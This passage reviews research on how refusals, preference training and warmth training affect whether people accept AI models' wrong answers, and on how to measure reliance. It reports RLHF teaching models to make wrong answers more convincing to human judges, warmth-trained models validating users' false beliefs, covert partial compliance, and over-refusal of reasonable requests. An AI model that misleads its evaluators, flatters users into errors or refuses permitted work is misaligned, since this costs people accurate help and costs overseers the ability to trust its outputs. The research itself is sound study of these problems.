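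The refusals also gave participants no reason to trust the other answers more. Half of the answers were wrong in every group, so the refusals had not filtered out errors, and people who ignored the refusals were right to do so. A system that says twice that it doesn't know and then gives eight wrong answers may not look careful, particularly to someone who recognises some of the mistakes. In related work, Navarrete and colleagues found that people rated unfamiliar statements as less credible when they appeared among obviously false statements than among obviously true ones. A chatbot that refuses occasionally and is otherwise nearly always right might make a different impression.

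Nahar and colleagues collected ratings but did not ask participants to act on the answers. Equal ratings don't guarantee equal reliance, as the quiz with the polite chatbot showed.

The replies also appeared in random order, which could have hidden part of an effect. On average, participants who saw two refusals had read a third of their answers before the first refusal, and those who saw four had read a fifth. The refusals could not have affected their ratings of those answers. The random order also prevented the researchers from testing whether people judged an answer differently just after a refusal.

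### How small an effect could the test have found?

Pennycook and colleagues needed thousands of people to find a very small effect, so an experiment with 599 people could easily miss an effect of the same size. The averages and standard errors that Nahar and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of how likely such a miss was.

The first headline study found a rise of 0.011 for untagged headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. That is equivalent to about 0.045 points on Nahar and colleagues' scale, which runs from 1 to 5. Their difference between the group without refusals and the other four groups combined, averaged over right and wrong answers, would typically vary by chance by about 0.057 points from one experiment to the next (its standard error), which is more than the equivalent rise.

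To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, an experiment needs the effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error:

smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection = 2.8 × 0.057 = 0.16 points.

That is about three and a half times the size of Pennycook's effect. If refusals had an effect that small, this experiment would have had only about a one in eight chance of detecting it. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 5,000 people, split evenly between a system that refuses and one that doesn't. That is close to the number in the first headline study.

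The results do rule out a large effect. Averaged over right and wrong answers, ratings were 0.02 points lower when the system sometimes refused, with a 95% range from about 0.14 lower to 0.09 higher. A rise of 0.09 points is 0.022 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the effect could still be as large as the rises for untagged headlines (0.011) and unlabelled images (0.019). If participants had assumed that refusals filtered out errors, as in the invented example, and raised their confidence by 12 percentage points, ratings might have risen by nearly half a point. The experiment would almost certainly have detected that, even though some ratings came before the first refusal.

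Participants rated wrong answers 0.04 points higher on average if the system sometimes refused, which is the direction OpenAI worried about. The uncertainty range runs from 0.11 points lower to 0.18 points higher, so chance could explain the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the increase is 0.009, the same as the rise for untagged false headlines, but the match means little given that uncertainty. Ratings of right answers were 0.08 points lower, which chance could also explain.

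### Refusals on grounds of harm

Nahar and colleagues used only harmless questions, and the refusals that included a reason cited missing or conflicting information. Refusals of harmful requests might have a different effect. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb does not appear ignorant, so people might trust it more for being careful. But they may also see no connection between such a refusal and whether the chatbot's other answers are true.

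*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how people felt about refusals on grounds of harm, but not whether they believed other answers. Each of the 480 American participants was given eight requests, each with an invented motive. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to adapt them into something offensive. The chatbot complied fully or used one of four kinds of refusal, and participants rated the reply for qualities such as helpfulness and transparency.

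Participants preferred full compliance to every kind of refusal, even when their assigned motive was malicious. They disliked bare refusals such as "I can't answer that" most, and refusals also made them less willing to use the system again. These results don't support the idea that refusals make a system more appealing, but participants were playing a role and rating a reply that had just failed to give them what they asked for. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people rated their satisfaction with refusals between 1.2 and 1.9 out of 5, but the refusals did not detectably lower their ratings of the system or its other answers.

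Nahar and colleagues cite work by Pasch, who found that users strongly penalised refusals on ethical grounds compared with ordinary replies. But someone could resent a chatbot's caution and still assume that it is also careful about facts, so this finding doesn't show whether refusals affect trust in later answers. To test that, researchers would need to show people the same right and wrong answers from a system that either had or had not just refused a dangerous request, and count how many of each they accepted.

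Participants disliked refusals least when they took the form that Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, in which the chatbot appears to cooperate but gives a deliberately vague or incomplete reply and never says that it is refusing. Partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a bare refusal on every positive quality they measured. But a user who doesn't know that the chatbot has held something back may accept the reply as the full answer. Many users would probably not notice the gap, since most people in Park and colleagues' experiment missed skipped steps. Bare refusals are more irritating, but they make clear that the user still needs to find an answer.

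## What does training do to accuracy and expressed confidence?

The experiments described so far changed an answer's manner while keeping its content fixed. Developers can't easily change a real model's manner alone, because the training that shapes it can also change how often the model is right and how often it admits doubt. Training can change pleasantness and accuracy separately, and sometimes improves one while worsening the other, so people who trust pleasant answers can be misled.

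### How raters can teach a manner

Preference training relies on a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict which answers raters will choose, whether or not those answers are correct.

Suppose that raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one right answer and one wrong one. The answer that sounds more assured is right in half of the pairs. The raters have time to check 20 pairs, and they choose the right answer in all of them. In the other 80, they choose the more assured answer. They end up choosing the right answer in 60 pairs (the 20 they checked and half of the 80) and the more assured answer in 90 pairs (the 80 and half of the 20).

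Tone therefore predicts the raters' choices better than correctness does. Tone is also easier for the reward model to detect, since the reward model may also be unable to identify the right answer. The language model can then raise its score by always sounding assured, but it can be right more often only if it has the knowledge or can work out the answer. Better checking reverses the incentive. If the raters checked 80 of the 100 pairs, they would choose the right answer in 90 and the assured one in 60.

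### Errors that raters missed

Human raters seem to miss errors in text that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for errors in 1,500 AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to write some of these texts cautiously and others assertively. The researchers also checked 300 of the texts themselves.

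| Instruction to the model | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Texts with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Crowdworkers reported errors about one eleventh as often as the researchers did in assertive texts, but more than half as often in cautious ones. The researchers' percentages are rough, because they appear to come from only 57 assertive texts and 48 cautious ones. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid only 60 pence for each pair of texts, which gave them little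 reason to be thorough.

Complex language did not hide errors in the same way. Crowdworkers found errors in 4.4% of complex texts and 5.1% of simple ones, while the researchers found them in 18.6% and 25.0% respectively.

In a separate part of the study, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts and another group scored the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. If raters also penalise refusals more than errors on questions of fact, preference training will lead a model to guess when it lacks the answer.

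This study gives weaker evidence that training on such ratings makes models more assertive. At the same quality score, people rated Meta's Llama 2 as more assertive than Cohere's Command. Hosking and colleagues thought that Llama 2's more intensive preference training might be the reason, but they called the evidence preliminary, and the two models differ in many other ways.

### Why models seldom sound unsure

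*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) put 284 exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. When asked only for an answer, the models expressed certainty or doubt in about 5% of responses. When asked for a statement of certainty, step-by-step reasoning or both, they expressed certainty in 20% of answers and doubt in 14%. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for those that expressed doubt. The models date from 2023 and current ones are far more accurate, but their hedges already gave some information about which answers were wrong.

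Expressions of doubt seem to have become rarer during preference training. Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 that had only learned to continue text expressed doubt more often than certainty, as did a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on example answers. The versions with preference training expressed certainty more often than doubt.

Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency in a publicly available reward model. They had it score replies to questions about capital cities, and it gave plain replies an average of 4.03, replies that expressed certainty 0.82 and replies that expressed doubt −1.86. Developers usually train reward models so that, if one answer scores *d* points more than another, the chance that a rater would prefer it is

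1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

On that reading, the 5.89-point gap means raters would prefer the plain reply to the doubtful one more than 99% of the time.

The raters were far less one-sided than the reward model. In four collections of comparisons that developers used to train it, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%). The raters therefore seem to have disliked doubt without favouring certainty, and some may have had good reason, if the hedged answers were worse. Training may have exaggerated this mild preference, since the reward model's bias was much stronger. However, the model was tested on short replies about capitals, which are unlike most of what the raters compared.

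A model that doesn't express doubt will sound certain even if it never claims to be. When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI's answers, they relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements such as "I'm certain it's".

Overconfidence also did lasting harm to people's decisions in a trivia game where they learned after each question whether they had been right to rely on the AI. For one group of 25, the AI expressed certainty about five wrong answers during the first 20 questions. Over the remaining 30 questions, when the AI's wording matched its accuracy, this group correctly decided whether to rely on it 86% of the time. Another group of 25, whose AI had expressed doubt about five *right* answers, did so 98% of the time.

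The confidence a model expresses in words is separate from the confidence researchers measure from its probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the second kind before and after post-training, the stage that includes preference training and training to refuse. On multiple-choice exam questions, the calibration error, or average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.7 percentage points to 7.4.

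That comparison can't show which part of post-training made calibration worse. A model's confidence can still be useful when it is less well calibrated. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had all been through post-training, and their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training based on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes errors harder to spot. In a reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In a programming task, ten students had ten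 minutes to decide whether a program written by another small model worked.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments or one that had learned from users' general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

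| Task and source of reward | Rise in share of answers people approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the answers were right. It made people readier to accept answers, and it also seems to have made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the reading task, the share of answers they misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with the first reward model and from 40.8% to 48.2% with the second. Accepting more answers, right and wrong alike, would have left that share about the same, because about half of the answers were right.

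Before training, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot, for example because it started by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. Students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so they did not seem to be trying less hard.

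In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model saw fewer than 500 tokens of each during training. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the reading model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

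A follow-up experiment repeated one of the two reading set-ups with a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the stories. The follow-up did not repeat the part with human judges, so it is unknown whether the remaining errors were harder to spot. Missing text was a milder problem in the programming task, where about a third of the task descriptions were cut short.

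Wen and colleagues said that limited information was part of the design, because real raters often lack it too. This is partly persuasive, but commercial developers have every reason to give a model the text it is answering questions about. The experiment is good evidence of what a model learns when nothing in its training distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, as in the invented example with no checking, but not of how often this happens in practice.

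Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Preference training therefore need not make errors more persuasive if its signal follows correctness closely enough.

### Retraining for warmth

Training can also make models warmer without raters or a reward model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations more warmly without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

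*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the full rewriting instructions. These specified a style like that of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, but no emojis. When asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, one warm model replied that it was glad the user had raised something that "really matters", and then said that many such foods can contain it.

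The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst cases.

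The researchers also added a sentence or two to each question, for example saying that the user was sad or suggesting a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals when both received the same message.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
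| Question and admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Among contexts without a wrong belief, sadness widened the gap most, while anger and happiness made no detectable difference. Telling the models that the stakes were high or low made little difference. A wrong belief led both versions to make more errors, especially the warm ones. People who are upset and mistaken may therefore get the least accurate answers from a warm chatbot, although such messages may be rare among real questions of fact.

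Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could therefore easily miss the problem. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

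Any training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional. Depending on the model and the type of message, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of comparisons. Something about the warm replies, rather than retraining itself, therefore caused the damage.

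The cause is harder to identify. The instructions asked for validation as well as friendliness, and a model that learns to validate feelings may also learn to validate mistaken beliefs. GPT-4o may also have weakened some facts when it rewrote the replies. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, so they could have missed this. GPT-4o was also one of the models trained, and the researchers had to use a gentler training setting for its cold version than for its warm one. That could explain part of the difference for GPT-4o, but not for the other two models.

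Simply instructing three of the original models to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect. But when the user stated a wrong belief, it still lowered one model's accuracy by as much as 14 points and another's by 12. The study shows that warmth can reduce accuracy, but companies with larger training budgets may be able to avoid this, for example by rewarding warmth and accuracy together.

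People rated how warm the models sounded and checked a sample of the scoring, but the study did not test whether readers would believe the wrong answers. Retraining a model to be warmer could give users more wrong answers and, if they respond as Yazan and colleagues' participants did, make them more willing to accept them.

### What this says about harmlessness training

None of these four studies trained a model on harmlessness data alone. Wen and colleagues rewarded approval, and Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth. Zhou and colleagues included Anthropic's comparison data, but that data covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the main results combine it with three other datasets. So the bias against doubt could come from raters who wanted useful answers, and may have nothing to do with safety.

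In the warmth study, the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals but gave more wrong answers to ordinary questions. A user who judged accuracy by refusals would have seen little difference between a warm model and the more accurate original.

Training for harmlessness could also make a model sound *less* confident than it should. Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 how to make sloe gin, a liqueur that people commonly make at home. It gave no recipe and warned that making the drink might be illegal and that some recipes contain toxic ingredients. When told to sound uncertain, it said that it did not want to encourage anything harmful and that it did not fully understand the subject. A reader of that reply couldn't tell whether the model refused to avoid harm or because it lacked the knowledge to answer.

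Across all the models in that study, the instruction to be cautious raised refusals of reasonable requests from 3.5% to 24%. Harmlessness training may have a similar effect. If so, a model would hedge and refuse even when it isn't really uncertain, and its hedges would be a weaker sign of which answers are wrong. Llama 2 also had a standing instruction to avoid harmful content, so its training may not have been the only cause of the reply about gin.

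### How often current models guess

Training a model to be honest includes teaching it to say when it doesn't know. Many tests discourage this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 25% chance of being right gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis made this argument in November 2025, when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge.

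The main score on that test adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and stays the same if the model declines to answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, guessing scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so guessing scores better than declining only when *p* is above 50%.

The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all responses that are not correct, including refusals

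This is how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly rather than of all its answers. The firm's figures from October and November 2026 vary widely, even among the strongest models.

| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
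| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

The effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers, differs between companies. Small gaps in such a table would therefore mean little, but these gaps are not small.

What this means for a user also depends on how much the model knows. If a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate *h*, the chance that an answer it gives is right is

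a / (a + h × (1 − a)).

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a hallucination rate of 59%, it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly, so 72% of the answers it gives are right. If the second has a rate of 4%, it answers fewer than two wrongly, and 97% of its answers are right. But a third model that answers only 20 questions correctly and has a rate of 11% would be right in only 69% of the answers it gives. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't guarantee reliable answers, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

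Rates can change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The newer model declined to answer much more often, but its accuracy was only modestly higher. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, and the two later Gemini 4 models in the table had rates of 11% and 4%.

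In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so comparisons over time are only approximate. It is unclear, for example, whether GPT-6.2 Astra, at 59%, really guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did. But the revision is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%, and the fall from 92% to 51% came before it. Capable models therefore don't have to guess at a high rate, although it is not clear from the rates which part of training changed.

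## How could one measure whether harmlessness training worsens reliance?

To find out whether harmlessness training worsens reliance, researchers would have to compare how people respond to a model's right and wrong answers before and after the training. A hallucination rate is not enough, because it measures how often the model guesses wrongly but not how often people believe those guesses. Researchers can measure reliance in several ways, which sometimes give conflicting results about whether it has improved.

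### A small invented dataset

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees an AI model's answer to each one, and then gives a final answer. A second user, whose initial answers are the same, does this with a version of the model that has had harmlessness training. Both versions get the same 80 questions right, so any difference in the users' final answers comes from how they react to the model.

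| User's first answer | AI's answer | Questions | Final answer matches the AI, before training | Final answer matches the AI, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 22 | 25 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Without the AI, each user would have answered 62 questions correctly. With it, the first user answers 80 correctly (50 + 22 + 8) and the second answers 81 correctly (50 + 25 + 6).

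### Acceptance, sensitivity and response bias

The simplest measures are two acceptance rates:

acceptance of right answers = right AI answers accepted ÷ all right AI answers

acceptance of wrong answers = wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers

Acceptance of right answers rises from 90% (72 of 80) to 94% (75 of 80), so underreliance falls. Acceptance of wrong answers also rises, from 60% (12 of 20) to 70% (14 of 20), which means overreliance increases.

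A single combined rate would hide this. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two such rates that are common in this research. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Here the agreement fraction rises from 84% to 89% and the switch fraction from 62% to 74%, but neither shows whether the additional answers the user accepted were right.

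Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from response bias. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas. If *R* is the acceptance rate for right answers and *W* the rate for wrong ones, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(*R*) − z(*W*)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(*R*) + z(*W*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better sensitivity, and a lower c means that the user accepts answers more readily. In the invented data, d′ hardly changes (1.03 before and 1.01 after) while c falls from −0.77 to −1.03, so the second user accepts answers more readily but judges them about as well.

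Some real interventions produce the same pattern. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But the researchers detected no difference between right and wrong advice in how the explanations affected the rate at which people followed it. They therefore warned against concluding that explanations had helped people tell right advice from wrong.

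These measures don't show whether a lower c is a mistake. In a theoretical model, Berger and colleagues found that people whose own judgement is about as accurate as the AI's do best with a neutral bias, while people who are less accurate than the AI gain by accepting more of its advice. The formulas also fail when someone accepts every answer or none, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of accepted answers and 1 to the total. Someone who accepted all eight wrong answers would then have an acceptance rate of 8.5 ÷ 9, or 94%, instead of 100%.

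### Stated probability

Researchers can also ask users how likely each AI answer is to be right. The simplest comparison is

gap = average stated probability − share of answers that are right

Suppose both users give every answer they accept a 90% chance of being correct and every answer they reject a 40% chance. The first user accepts 84 answers and rejects 16, so their average estimate is 82%. The second accepts 89 and rejects 11, so their average is 84.5%. The AI is right 80% of the time, so the first user overestimates its accuracy by 2 points and the second by 4.5.

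Someone who said "80%" for every answer would have no gap but could not pick out a single error. The Brier score deals with this by averaging the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. The first user scores 0.146 and the second 0.149, while the person who always said "80%" would score 0.160. So both users know something about which answers are wrong, though the second scores slightly worse.

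Neither measure shows whether people act on an answer without checking it. A user who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be correct may act on it when choosing a film but check it when choosing a drug dose.

### Changing one's mind for good reasons

Of the 12 wrong answers that the first user accepted, eight were mistakes that the user had already made. The AI confirmed those errors but did not cause them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right. They use two ratios:

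relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the person switched to a right AI answer ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

In the invented data, RAIR rises from 73% (22 of 30) to 83% (25 of 30), and RSR falls from 67% (8 of 12) to 50% (6 of 12). Reporting only RAIR would make this look like an improvement. The two measures can also move in opposite directions in real studies. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations that used examples had a higher RAIR than people given explanations that highlighted features of the case, but a lower RSR than people given no explanation.

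Schemmer and colleagues also propose that reliance is appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The AI alone gets 80 questions right. The first user, working with the AI, also gets 80 and fails this test, while the second gets 81 and passes, despite abandoning more right answers. A test based on total accuracy can't show whether the AI is leading people into more errors, because gains elsewhere may outweigh them.

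RAIR and RSR leave out the 58 questions on which the user and the AI agreed from the start, including eight that both got wrong. They also require users to answer before seeing the AI's answer, which most chatbot users never do. Passi and colleagues describe a looser version that counts any agreement with a right AI answer as correct reliance on AI. That would give the first user 90% instead of 73%, so results from papers that use different versions are not comparable.

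### Comparison with an ideal user

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal user who sees the same information and knows how often the AI and the person are right in each kind of case, but not which particular answers are wrong.

Suppose that the invented questions cover geography and botany. In geography, the user and the AI disagree on 26 questions, and the AI is right on 24 of them. In botany, they disagree on 16, and the AI is right on six. An ideal user would follow the AI in geography and keep their own answers in botany, which gives 50 + 24 + 10 = 84 right answers. The AI alone would get 80 and the user alone would get fewer, so combining the two well adds four right answers.

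Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. The ideal level here is 26 ÷ 42, or 62%. They then split the person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (ideal score − best score possible at the person's reliance level) ÷ (ideal score − best score of AI or person alone)

discrimination loss = (best score possible at the person's reliance level − person's score) ÷ (ideal score − best score of AI or person alone)

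The first user also follows the AI in 26 of the 42 disagreements, so the reliance loss is zero. But the user follows it in the wrong cases and scores 80 instead of 84, so the discrimination loss is (84 − 80) ÷ 4 = 1. The second user follows the AI 31 times and scores 81. Even with the best choice of 31 cases, a user would have to follow the AI on five botany questions and would average 82.75. The reliance loss is (84 − 82.75) ÷ 4 = 0.31, and the discrimination loss is (82.75 − 81) ÷ 4 = 0.44.

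The framework detects that the second user relies on the AI more often than an ideal user would. But researchers shouldn't treat discrimination loss as a measure of sensitivity, because it falls by more than half even though d′ is slightly lower. Discrimination loss falls because relying on the AI too often lowers the best possible score, which leaves less to lose by choosing the wrong cases.

The split can change how researchers interpret an experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study of law school admission questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on AI too much. People did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so advising people to trust the AI less would have helped little.

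The main difficulty is working out what an ideal user could know. This is easy with two topics but harder with chatbot questions, which are all worded differently. Guo and colleagues could give only upper and lower limits for text-based tasks. Their method also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, whereas a chatbot user may combine the two or look for a third answer.

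### Why trust ratings are not enough

Schemmer and colleagues' experiment shows why trust ratings can't replace these measures. They asked 199 people to spot fake hotel reviews with AI advice, and about half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. Highlighting raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, but average trust barely changed, at 4.45 out of 7 without it and 4.40 with it.

Trust ratings can also miss an increase in overreliance. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people AI recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. The AI first asked half of the people two questions about their preferences. This group accepted 52% of faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, but the two groups' ratings of trust in the assistant were not detectably different. Even so, the people who were asked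 questions tended to agree that this had made them trust the final response more.

The questions also raised acceptance of faultless recommendations, from 61% to 76%. The group percentages give a d′ of 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them, while c fell from 0 to −0.38. An attentive manner seems to have made people more accepting without making them worse at telling faultless recommendations from faulty ones. However, the recommendations also followed people's stated preferences, so some of the added acceptance may have been justified.

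Asking people how much they rely on an AI, instead of how much they trust it, helps only a little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

Even if people rated their trust honestly, their ratings wouldn't show whether harmlessness training had worsened reliance. Trust might rise after the training because the model had become more accurate, in which case the rise would be justified. A rating of the whole system also can't show whether people accepted more of its right answers or more of its wrong ones.

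### Splitting accepted errors into parts

Harmlessness training could change how many questions a model answers and how often it is wrong, as well as how people react. A simple product keeps these apart:

accepted errors = share of questions answered × share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted

The untrained model in the invented example answers everything, is wrong 20% of the time, and has 60% of its wrong answers accepted:

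1.00 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 accepted errors per 100 questions.

Now suppose that the trained model also refuses 5% of questions and that people accept 70% of its wrong answers:

0.95 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.133.

Accepted errors rise by about 11%, because the increase in acceptance outweighs the refusals. But if training also reduces the error rate to 15%, the result is

0.95 × 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.10.

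In this last case, people still accept 70% of wrong answers, so overreliance is just as bad, but they end up with fewer false beliefs than before training. The break-even error rate is about 18%. A study that measured only acceptance would report harm, while one that measured only accepted errors would miss that people had become less critical, which could matter later, for example if they used a less accurate model.

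In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) similarly multiplied how often a model's strongly worded answers were wrong by how often people relied on such answers. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, which should have made Japanese speakers safer. But the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. This cancelled out the benefit, so measuring only the model's behaviour would have been misleading.

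Their method is also one of the closest things to a standard test of human reliance. Participants see a hard trivia question and only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and choose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. Researchers can easily repeat the test with many phrases. But participants never see the AI's full answer, so the test measures their willingness to rely on the AI, not their ability to spot errors.

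Developers' evaluations often don't measure reliance. To test OpenAI's newer safety training, Yuan and colleagues had human reviewers score replies for safety from 0 to 3 and rank them for helpfulness and "balance". These ratings are useful for comparing replies, but they don't show whether a reader would accept a false one.

Most research on manner measures only one factor in the product, such as error rates in the warmth retraining study or acceptance in experiments with prewritten answers.

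The product counts all errors equally, although harmlessness training may remove some of the most dangerous ones. Researchers should therefore also add up accepted errors weighted by the damage each could do. The product also leaves out what users lose when the model refuses the other 5% of questions, some of which it would have answered correctly.

### The experiment

Researchers could start with a model trained to be helpful, give some copies harmlessness training, and give others the same number of extra training steps on ordinary requests. Comparing a single model before and after harmlessness training would not separate the effect of that training from the effect of more training of any kind. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends changing one thing at a time, and points out that a larger dataset usually also means more training steps.

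Researchers would need several separately trained models of each kind, however many participants they recruit, because that paper also found that safety results varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

The researchers would ask each copy the same factual questions many times and keep the questions to which both kinds of model sometimes gave the same right answer and sometimes the same wrong one. Each participant would then see either a right or a wrong answer to a given question, chosen at random, so that differences in difficulty between questions wouldn't look like differences in sensitivity.

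**Style.** Half of the participants would read the models' original wording, and the rest would read neutral rewrites with the same claims in the same order, a fixed layout and nearly equal length. Reviewers who did not know which model wrote each answer would check that the rewrites had not added or removed facts, reasons, doubts or sources. This check is important because reasons and sources affect reliance differently. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

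If people accept more wrong answers from the trained model in its original style but not in the neutral style, the cause is probably its style. If the difference remains in the neutral style, the trained model must be giving more persuasive reasons or leaving out useful ones. Length is part of a model's original style, so testing another set of original answers, cut to equal length, could show how much length contributes.

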